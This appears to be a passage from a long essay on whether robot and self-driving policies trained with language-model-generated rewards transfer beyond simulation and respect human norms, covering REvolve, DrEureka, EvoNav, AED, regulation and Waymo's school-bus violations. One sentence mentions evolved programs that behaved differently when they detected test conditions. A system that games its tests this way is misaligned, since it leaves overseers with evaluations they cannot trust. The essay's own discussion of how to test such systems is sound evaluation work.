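Reading a reward function is still worthwhile because it takes minutes, while training one generation of REvolve's driving policies took about 50 hours. A reader with a list of what matters to cyclists would see that the winning reward has no term for the distance between the car and a cyclist, and could work out with a little arithmetic that it penalizes crashes too lightly. But if an engineer then added a penalty for close passes, they couldn't tell from the code whether the car would learn to give cyclists more room or to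 brake hard and stay behind them even when the road was otherwise empty.

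## Whether the behaviour holds outside the simulator it was trained in

Training a car on the revised reward would show how it treats cyclists, but only on the simulated roads where it trained. Learning how it behaves elsewhere requires testing whether the result transfers, which can mean three things. A reward function transfers if it can train a good new policy in a new environment. A policy transfers if it can control a physical machine after training only in simulation. Conduct transfers if people who took no part in the training find that the machine treats them properly. The third kind of transfer is the most relevant to human norms, but the first two are much easier to test.

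### REvolve's reward in two new settings

Hazra and colleagues took the best reward function from their human-guided search and used it to train cars from scratch in two other simulated settings. One had marked lanes and a completely different landscape, with traffic much like that in the original setting. The other was busier, with several cars manoeuvring at once. They also trained cars on Eureka's reward and the expert-written one, and had a human drive in both settings. The table gives each driver's average score on the hand-written driving formula and the average number of steps before the run ended.

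| Driver | Score, new landscape | Steps out of 1,500 | Score, busier traffic | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve's reward | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Eureka's reward | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert-written reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's reward worked fairly well in the new landscape, where its car lasted for about three quarters of the full run. In busier traffic, the car lasted for less than a seventh of a run, while the human finished every run, even though the car's score of 0.68 was close to the human's 0.75.

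The two figures are compatible because the score must be an average over the steps the car actually drove. If the formula had spread the points over all 1,000 steps, a car that drove 135 of them could have scored at most 0.135. A collision costs one point on the step where it happens, and then the run is over. Suppose the car earns 0.69 per step for 134 steps and crashes on the next one. Its average is

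$$\frac{134 \times 0.69 - 1}{135} \approx 0.68$$

so the crash lowers the score by little more than a hundredth of a point. If the missing steps counted as zero, REvolve's car would score about 0.09 in busy traffic and the human would still score 0.75. REvolve would keep its lead over Eureka (0.06) and the expert (0.03), but nobody would describe any of the three as close to human.

The formula may also have understated how well the human drove. The human's score fell from 0.95 to 0.75 in the busier setting, even though they completed every run. Traffic probably made them slow down or move over, both of which lower the score.

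Hazra and colleagues suggest that the car's vision system sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. This is plausible because the car trained with the expert's reward lasted only 71 steps, even though that reward, unlike REvolve's, includes the distance to the object ahead. If the cars didn't reliably detect traffic, the test is weak evidence about whether REvolve's reward encourages the right behaviour in traffic.

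Hazra and colleagues report scores and steps for the new settings but no human ratings, so there is no evidence on whether the driving was considerate as well as successful. In their summary of the project, they write that their agents "align closely with human driving standards", and they mention the new settings only as an improvement over expert-written rewards.

### How DrEureka moves a policy onto a robot

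Even a policy that finishes every simulated run can fail on a real machine. A simulator gets friction, motor strength and many other details slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on the wrong values. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to deal with this. They describe the problem as

$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\ F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big)$$

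The learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ trains the policy with reward $R$ in the simulator $M$, but the policy's fitness $F$ depends on how it does in the real world $M^*$, which is unavailable during training. The search has to choose both $R$ and $\mathcal{T}$, the range of physical conditions to train under.

In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues first add a safety instruction to Eureka's prompt, telling GPT-4 to include reward terms for qualities such as stability and smoothness. An ordinary search tends to favour rewards without safety terms, because a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. Adding a penalty afterwards instead would require an engineer to choose its weight, and too large a weight can make a robot overly cautious.

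Next, the system tests which physical conditions the resulting policy works under. It runs the policy while varying one setting at a time, such as friction or gravity, and keeping the others at their normal values. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that setting.

GPT-4 then receives these limits and selects which settings to vary during training and by how much. In one case it chose the lower half of the range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task didn't involve bouncing, and varied gravity slightly to imitate gentle slopes. It writes 16 of these plans, and a new policy trains under each one while the simulator varies the physics within the chosen ranges. This technique, called domain randomisation, makes a policy more likely to work in the real world because it has learned to handle many slightly different simulated conditions.

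### What the physical robots achieved

Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Training | Speed (metres per second) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| DrEureka, best of 16 policies | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Reward and randomisation designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
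| DrEureka's reward without randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Eureka's reward without randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot trained with plain Eureka didn't walk, although Eureka had selected its reward for doing well in simulation. The reward written with the safety instruction produced a walking robot even without randomisation. Each result comes from a single reward function, so luck in the search could explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that the reward mattered at least as much as the randomisation.

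The average speed of DrEureka's policies is a fairer comparison with the human design than the speed of its best policy. Each of the 16 policies trained under different physics, so Ma and colleagues couldn't compare them in simulation and had to try them all on the robot. Someone who could test only one would expect it to reach about 1.66 metres per second. That is still faster than the human design's 1.32, although the human design's speed varied a lot between trials (standard deviation 0.44).

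The tolerance test was essential. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without it, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately set off the protection that cuts power to the motors. With the test, the best policy also walked on artificial grass, with socks on its feet and along a pavement outdoors, where it matched or beat the human design.

In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube that it could neither see nor track. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube about one and a half times, compared with about half a turn for the human design. The average DrEureka policy managed about three quarters of a turn but lasted 16 seconds, while the human design lasted the full 20.

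The researchers then tried a task with no existing human design, balancing the four-legged robot on a yoga ball. The simulator couldn't model the soft ball properly. On a real ball in the laboratory, the robot stayed up for 15 seconds on average, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes, over grass and wooden bridges and while someone kicked the ball.

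These impressive results are all speeds, distances, rotations and times. Ma and colleagues come closest to measuring the manner of movement when they compare the forces at the robot's hips. The comparison shows that randomising over too wide a range makes the robot strain, which matters mainly for the robot itself. The safety instruction also specifies steady, smooth movement, which protects the machine and may look better. It doesn't mention people nearby, and the outdoor walking test took place on an empty pavement.

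Some of the behaviour that raters dislike can make a physical machine fail. A simulated humanoid can flail without consequence, but a real one that overworks its motors may cut out or fall over. Testing on hardware could therefore remove some of the strangest movement without any human votes. It wouldn't stop a car from passing too close to a cyclist, because the car works just as well when it leaves half a metre as when it leaves two.

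### Measuring success without measuring manner

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that policies from simulations guided by language models had reached real robots before DrEureka, but engineers still set up the transfer by hand. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes another early system, Text2Reward. On 13 of 17 object-handling tasks, policies trained with its rewards did about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. The comparison measured how well the robot performed the task, not how gently it handled objects.

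*Text2Touch* (2025) applied reward search to a harder problem, rotating an object in a robot hand by touch. It generated 2,000 reward functions with five language models and four styles of prompt, then chose the best from each model for full training. The rewards had to work with the touch readings and other quantities supplied to the model, and they were much simpler than the human-designed one. In simulation, the study compared them by the number of rotations per attempt and the length of each attempt, so a hand that jerks an object round could score as well as one that turns it smoothly.

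*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested generated rewards on a physical robot while people, not a trained policy, controlled it remotely. The robot attempted tasks such as picking up a cube and lifting a pot, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. The researchers then checked whether each reward gave the successful attempts a higher average than the failed ones. Rewards from their method separated success from failure with 96.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.9 per cent for a simpler method, which is barely better than guessing.

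Testing the reward on recordings of people steering the robot avoids the risk of damaging the robot, but it doesn't show what a policy would do to earn the reward. People are unlikely to happen on the exploits that a learning algorithm finds. The method could easily test how the robot does a task as well as whether it succeeds. If the operators also recorded themselves lifting the pot roughly without dropping it, the researchers could check whether a gentle lift earns a higher reward than a rough one.

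*Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need examples of bad behaviour, uses a more suitable standard. It treats people's comparisons of real robot runs as correct and measures how well each reward model's ranking agrees with them. Whether this covers how the robot carries out a task depends on what people were asked to compare, but they can at least object to behaviour that a count of successes leaves out.

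Robots controlled in other ways are improving quickly. Li and colleagues report that AMP1, a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 controls a robot arm by writing code, succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across twelve tasks, compared with 30 for a leading policy that had learned to control robots directly. Only AMP1 could recover from robot errors, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without that advantage. AMP1 didn't involve reward search, so these figures aren't evidence for that method, but they are strong evidence that AI systems can handle objects outside simulation.

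The survey finds that researchers rarely measure whether success in a simulator carries over to the physical world. One reason is that every trial takes time on a real robot. Another is that a real kitchen has no built-in score, so success has to be judged some other way. In one test of 13 automatic detectors, the best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at deciding whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that often can't tell whether a pot has reached the stove is unlikely to judge reliably whether the robot put it down considerately.

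### A robot in a simulated crowd

Moving through a crowd depends much more on social norms than lifting a pot does. *EvoNav* searches for rewards that train a robot to cross a busy square without hitting anyone. The square is 12 metres on each side and holds up to 20 people, and the robot moves at up to 1 metre per second.

The search saves computation by training few policies in full. It first checks whether each reward ranks recorded journeys in roughly the same order as a simple rule, which puts reaching the goal first, progress second and collisions last. The rewards that pass go through 16 rounds of very short training and three rounds of full training. During these rounds, the language model receives several measures of the robot's behaviour, including two that concern courtesy: the share of time the robot spends in places people are about to enter, and how close it comes to people.

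The people are also simulated, using a standard collision-avoidance formula to steer them, and the study used no human raters or physical robot. The table shows the results when the simulated people varied in speed and size and could change destination. The study trained the same kind of policy with each of the four rewards.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Time spent intruding | Average closest distance |
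|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.44 m |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 0.44 m |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 0.42 m |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 0.42 m |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal more often than the others and hit fewer people, but it spent almost twice as much time in people's way as the robot with the hand-written reward. The Eureka and CARD robots also intruded more than the robot with the hand-written reward, so searches that aim mainly at success may generally produce this behaviour. When the simulated people kept the same traits and goals throughout, the share of time EvoNav's robot spent in people's way rose to 8.9 per cent, while the share for the robot with the hand-written reward fell to 3.1 per cent.

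EvoNav's robot probably passes closer to people because it takes shorter routes, averaging 20.4 metres compared with 21.3 for the hand-written reward. A more direct route through a crowd leaves less space around people. In the paper's example scene, the robot trained with the hand-written reward goes straight through a group while EvoNav's robot goes round it, but one scene can't outweigh the averages, which show EvoNav's robot passing closer to people.

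This case shows especially clearly that a more successful robot isn't necessarily more courteous, because the designers measured courtesy and showed the figures to the language model. The model had to balance those figures against success, speed and path length, and no person checked whether the resulting trade-off was acceptable. Some pedestrians might accept a robot that gets in their way more often if it hits them less often, but others might reasonably expect it to do neither.

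The simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot. One advantage is that the robot can't learn to rely on people jumping out of its way. But it also can't learn what to do when someone slows down to let it through or when two people part to make room, and much of the courtesy on a pavement consists of such exchanges.

### Whether transfer is only an engineering problem

Supporters can reply that these are unfinished engineering problems. Hazra and colleagues call real-world use a key question for future work, and cite the yoga-ball robot as evidence that a policy from reward search can transfer from simulation to the real world. DrEureka changed a reward search that had produced a motionless robot into one that produced a fast walker, without an engineer tuning the simulator's physics. Researchers could similarly vary how simulated people behave until the policy can cope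 with anyone.

EvoNav provides some evidence that the behaviour holds outside the training simulator. Moving from people with fixed traits to people with varied ones lowered the hand-written reward's success rate from 94.0% to 89.4%, but lowered EvoNav's by only 2.4 percentage points. A searched reward can apparently handle some variety in how people move.

The reply is convincing for friction and motor strength. It is less convincing for norms, because a more realistic simulation can make a robot less courteous. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian reach a narrow doorway at the same time. If the robot waits, the delay costs it 2 points. If it goes first and the pedestrian stops, it loses nothing. If the pedestrian keeps walking, they collide and the robot loses 20 points, the penalty in the simple reward from which EvoNav starts its search. When a pedestrian stops with probability $q$, going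 first costs $20(1-q)$ points on average, so the robot should go first if

$$20(1-q) < 2, \quad\text{that is, if } q > 0.9$$

In a simulation where nobody reacts to the robot, $q$ is zero and the robot learns to wait. If engineers replace the simulated pedestrians with realistic ones, 99 per cent of whom stop for a robot about to cut in front of them, going first loses only 0.2 points on average. The robot then learns from the same reward to go first every time. It reaches its goal sooner and seldom hits anyone. The simulation and the policy have both improved by the usual measures, but the robot now never gives way, and almost everyone it meets has to give way to it.

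An engineer could penalise the robot for making someone stop. With these numbers, a penalty of about 1.8 points would be enough to make waiting the better choice. But the robot would then always wait, even for a person holding the door open for it, unless the reward distinguished people who offer to stop from people who have to. Someone also has to decide how much of an imposition it is to make a stranger stop before better engineering can help the robot meet that standard. Human raters could help set it if they saw the encounter from the pedestrian's side.

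People also change in response to the machine. DrEureka can measure how much friction a policy tolerates and train within those limits because the floor's friction doesn't change in response to the robot. In its notation, the real world $M^*$ stays the same whichever policy is chosen, but among people $M^*$ depends on the policy. Pedestrians who find that delivery robots always stop may start stepping out in front of them, so a robot that copes in its first week may be stuck at the kerb by its second month. If engineers respond by making it more assertive, people will adjust again. Varying the simulated crowd prepares a robot for many kinds of pedestrian, but not for the habits people will form after meeting it, so a trial with the public would have to last long enough for those habits to develop.

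## What evidence would show a match with human norms

A long public trial is expensive and exposes people to the machine's mistakes, so it makes sense to run cheaper tests first. The table gives one possible order of tests for a self-driving car.

| Test | What a pass would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings by outsiders, including cyclists | People with no stake in the system think the driving meets the norm | Whatever the recording hides |
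| Measurement of gaps, speeds and forces | The car stays within limits that are hard to judge by eye | Parts of the norm that have no number |
| Scenarios where courtesy costs time | The car follows the norm when breaking it would pay | Situations nobody thought to include |
| Deliberate search for failures | Bad driving is hard to provoke | How often it happens in ordinary traffic |
| Physical trials with bystanders | People who meet the car think it treats them properly | Rare events |
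| Monitoring in service | How often recorded violations happen on real roads | Violations that nobody records |

### Writing the norm down first

Before any of these tests, someone must define a violation. For driving, the law offers a starting point. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft from June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the principles were still a draft then.

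Several of the ten draft principles cover more than avoiding crashes. Vehicles should follow the Highway Code, including its 1.5-metre gap for cyclists, as well as the law. They should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people, and should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. If developers use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, those drivers should be sober, attentive and law-abiding. Recordings of drivers who pass cyclists too closely would therefore be a poor basis for comparison.

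The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce enough data, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft instead describes behaviour that an assessor can test. This also fits how people think about driving, since participants in six public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe what such a driver does.

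Driving examiners already judge behaviour against a stated standard, so their verdicts are closer to judgements about a norm than votes for the better of two clips are. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to set its benchmark at the level of a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

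International rules are less specific. In June 2026, a UN forum approved a draft regulation that requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, their written safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do.

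In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) says a manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or use a set of behaviours. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with different ideas of careful driving.

These standards mainly cover safety, and a car's driving can be safe but discourteous. For courtesy, testers would have to find out whether a norm exists. They could show drivers and cyclists recordings of human driving and ask them what they think is wrong and what they expect most other people to say. If the answers divide evenly on how to merge, for example, merging shouldn't be part of a pass-or-fail test.

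### Raters who did not help build the system

The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did not know the source of each clip, but both had worked on the study. A stronger test would use outside raters, many of them cyclists, and include footage from the bicycle. The raters would judge whether the car met the written standard rather than which of two cars was better.

The study had two features worth copying. First, raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. A test of norms should treat such clips as missing evidence, not as passes. Second, raters were shown some clips again without warning. They repeated their own completion mark 84 per cent of the time, but the two raters agreed with each other on only 42 per cent of the clips they shared. Most of their disagreement on completion therefore came from using the scale differently rather than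 from carelessness. For naturalness, the figures were 62 and 53 per cent, but there were too few clips to tell which explanation was right.

Testers should also mix in recordings of human drivers passing a bicycle at known distances, some of them too close. If raters accept 30 per cent of the passes that are too close, they have probably missed a similar share of the car's violations.

### Measuring what raters can't see

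Instruments can detect some of what raters miss, such as the three-kilonewton press on a simulated patient's arm. The BIRD researchers judged that force against ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with separate limits for sustained and momentary contact. A test should compare the highest force in each attempt, not the average, with the relevant limit, which may need to be lower for a frail patient than for a healthy worker. It should also use a physical dummy with sensors and soft padding instead of a simulator.

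For overtaking, the equivalent measurements are the smallest gap, the speed of the pass and how hard anyone else had to brake. A car could always leave 1.5 metres and still follow a cyclist closely for a minute before passing, and these measurements would not show that unless someone also measured the following distance.

### Making courtesy expensive

On a wide, empty road, a car can leave a cyclist plenty of room with almost no delay, so it may do so whatever it has learned. A better test would make the courteous choice slow the car down and vary the delay. For example, the car could follow a cyclist in a lane that stays too narrow for a safe pass for 5 seconds, 20 seconds, one minute or three minutes. If the car waits for 20 seconds but squeezes past when the wait would be a minute, testers learn roughly how much delay it will accept. Some careful people should drive the same course for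 comparison, because they may also run out of patience or pull over to let a queue pass.

Testers can also change one detail at a time. They could replace the cyclist with a stationary trailer of the same width, which needs less room because it has no rider who might wobble or be startled. They could also use a horse rider or someone in a wheelchair, neither of whom appeared during the search. If the car leaves room only for bicycles, it has learned only part of the norm. Some runs should look like ordinary driving, since Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when they detected test conditions.

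### Using reward search to find failures

A search can look for scenarios that people haven't thought of. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reward search to do this. It leaves the car under test unchanged and trains the cars around it to make it crash through its own fault. GPT-4o writes six reward functions for each type of accident, and a person watches the resulting crashes and chooses the best reward.

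Determining who is to blame for an accident is the hard part. In one case, 62 per cent of the recorded accidents did not count because the tested car wasn't at fault. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second reward to favour the intended kind of accident, which raised its share from 37 to 89 per cent.

In every run on a simulated motorway with two hostile cars, the search made one driving policy cause a crash while changing lanes to the left. An earlier system with a hand-written reward did this in 34 per cent of runs. The search was less successful at a roundabout, where its rate never exceeded 24 per cent and the hand-written reward did better in four of 18 comparisons.

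A low failure rate can mean that the car drives well or that the search was poor. To tell which, testers could first run the search on a car with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, a low failure rate is only weak evidence that a car drives well.

The method would need some changes to test courtesy. Qiu and colleagues looked for three types of crash in a simple simulator. A search for discourtesy would instead reward the surrounding traffic when the car passes a cyclist too closely. It would also have to limit the other road users to realistic behaviour, because a close pass caused by a cyclist swerving into the car's path is not evidence of how courteous the car is. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the reward limited how sharply the hostile cars could steer and accelerate.

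### How many clean encounters are enough

A failure search can show that a car is capable of a close pass, but not how often one would happen. Estimating that requires a large sample of ordinary encounters. If the car breaks the norm at a rate $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

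$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a car passes too closely less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If they see one violation, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about $4.7/n$ for $n$ encounters, so they need about 47,000 in total.

Published reward-search studies are far smaller than this. The table shows the strongest claim each study could support if every judgement had covered a separate encounter and no rater had seen a violation.

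| Study | Size | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo comparison with people | At most 100 pairs | 1 in 34 |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | 257 clips | 1 in 86 |
| REvolve's driving search | 1,400 judgements | 1 in 470 |
| Needed for the example | 30,000 encounters | 1 in 10,000 |

These limits are generous. REvolve's raters split their comparisons among 112 policies, and a policy that appeared in 25 comparisons without a fault could still misbehave in about 11 per cent of clips. The studies also weren't designed to count violations, and most clips contained no cyclists or pedestrians.

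Missed violations further raise the number of clean encounters needed. If raters notice only a share $s$ of violations, the limit becomes about $3/(sn)$. If they miss 30 per cent, supporting the same claim would take about 43,000 clean encounters.

Encounters in the same place also tend to turn out alike. If testers record $m$ encounters at each location, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes there are on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample is worth only about

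$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent encounters. With 300 encounters at each of 100 junctions and a $\rho$ of just 0.01, 30,000 encounters are worth about 7,500, and the limit rises to one in 2,500. A record with no violations gives testers no way to estimate $\rho$, so it is safer to use many locations.

Whether one in 10,000 is the right target depends on the harm and on how often careful people cause it. If careful drivers pass cyclists too closely once in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters without a close pass would show that a self-driving car does at least as well. Testing for one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters, which a simulator can easily produce while measuring every gap. On real roads, a car that meets ten cyclists an hour would need 3,000 hours of driving, which is practical for a small fleet but not for one prototype.

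### Trials with bystanders

A physical trial has to measure how the machine treats people as well as whether it completes its task. DrEureka tested real robots but didn't measure courtesy, while EvoNav measured courtesy only among simulated people. A useful trial would have observers count how often people brake, step aside or give up their turn, and interviewers ask people afterwards how the machine had treated them.

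People may judge a car differently if they know that it has no driver. Researchers could hide the driver's seat and have careful people drive some of the journeys, so that bystanders couldn't tell whether a person was driving. If bystanders still complain more often about the self-driven journeys than the human-driven ones, prejudice against machines can't be the explanation.

Interviews in the first week and again several months later would help show whether people's habits had changed. Bystanders wouldn't have volunteered for such a trial, so a car should enter one only after passing the earlier tests. Even a good trial would probably be too small to reveal a fault that appears once in several thousand encounters.

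### What school buses revealed about robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. In October, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after one drove around a stopped school bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. The regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

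Waymo had updated the software by mid-November and issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault made cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. Raters who saw a clip that ended when the car stopped would therefore have approved of its behaviour.

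The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

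A test of the driving policy alone would have missed this failure, because the remote assistant was also involved. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Someone who judged only by what most drivers did that morning would have concluded that passing was normal, although state law forbids it. This is a good reason to compare self-driving cars with careful drivers rather than average ones.

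No crash occurred in Austin that day, so collision statistics would not include the incident. Waymo's collision record is strong. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. A low crash rate is important, but it doesn't show whether a car waits for children when it should.

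In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six more.

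Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. To estimate a violation rate, the regulator would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met. If they had met 3,000 and passed none illegally, the upper limit on that rate would be about one in 1,000.

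Waymo's case shows that a driving system can have a good safety record over tens of millions of miles and still break a clear rule that protects children. It is not evidence for or against reward search, because Waymo is not known to use the method and the official findings describe what its cars did, not how the company trained them.

The school district discovered many of these violations, which also shows the value of monitoring by someone other than the manufacturer. The bus in the January incident had cameras for recording vehicles that failed to stop. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and fit vehicles with data recorders, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In Britain, ministers will have to report each year on whether self-driving vehicles meet the safety principles. Neither arrangement will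 record close passes unless the data include the vehicle's distance from the cyclist. Reports and camera footage from cyclists could provide some of the missing evidence.

### A study that could settle the dispute

None of these tests would show whether human raters had made the difference. For that, researchers would need to run the same search with and without them. In a suitable driving simulator, with cyclists, pedestrians and narrow lanes, they could compare three versions:

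- In one, a formula for progress, smoothness and collisions chooses which reward functions survive.
- In another, raters choose the driving they prefer.
- In the third, the same group of raters choose the driving that better meets a written norm.

Everything else should be identical across versions. The language model should receive the same automatic feedback in each, so that any difference comes from the choice of survivors and not from raters' comments. The model's list of variables should include the sideways gap to other road users. Half of the raters should be regular cyclists.

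Each search could train 16 policies per generation for 16 generations, or 256 in total. The best policies after 1, 4 and 16 generations would give results for searches of 16, 64 and 256 policies, so the researchers wouldn't need to run the smaller searches separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the early rounds of long searches in one of its experiments to show what shorter ones would have found.

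With ten searches per version, the study would train 7,680 policies. REvolve's driving policies each needed 50 processor-hours. At that rate, training would take 384,000 processor-hours and be too expensive for most research groups. The BIRD study's humanoid policies needed only about 0.6 processor-hours each, which would bring the total down to about 4,500. If raters made 200 comparisons per generation, as in REvolve, the two versions with raters would need 64,000 judgements and about 1,240 hours of viewing, which a paid panel could do.

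The searches would produce 90 winning cars, one for each search at each size. Each would drive the same 400 encounters, many of them on new roads or in situations where driving courteously takes longer. Careful human drivers would face the same encounters. Instruments would measure the gaps, and outsiders who didn't know how each car had been trained would judge a sample of clips against the written norm. 400 encounters per car would be enough to compare the three versions, but not to certify any one car as safe.

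Ten searches per version would be enough to detect a large effect. If the share of encounters in which a car follows the norm typically varies by 15 percentage points between searches, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 20 points between two versions.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement steers the search to the right behaviour | Both versions with raters produce fewer violations than the formula | Raters approve of the cars more, but violations don't fall |
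| The search learns the judge's errors | In larger searches, raters' approval keeps rising while violations increase | Violations keep falling as the search grows |
| Norms are more than what raters prefer | Choosing by the norm produces fewer violations than choosing by preference, especially when courtesy costs time | Both ways of choosing do equally well, even in those situations |

More than one of the predictions could be true. Raters could reduce violations at every search size and still do better when asked about the norm, which would support both the first and third positions. Sceptics could reply that 256 policies are too few for serious errors to appear, so they should say before the study starts how large a search would have to be. Their milder claim, that the winner is worse than its rating suggests, could be true even if violations kept falling. To test it, the researchers would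 compare how often the search's own raters judged that the winning cars had met the norm with how often the outsiders did.

An extra version could add the 1.5-metre figure and other published rules to the formula. If its cars followed those rules as well as the cars chosen by raters did, engineers would have good reason to write down such rules where they can. The raters would then matter most for considerate behaviour that has no published figure, such as how long to wait behind a cyclist before looking for a chance to pass.
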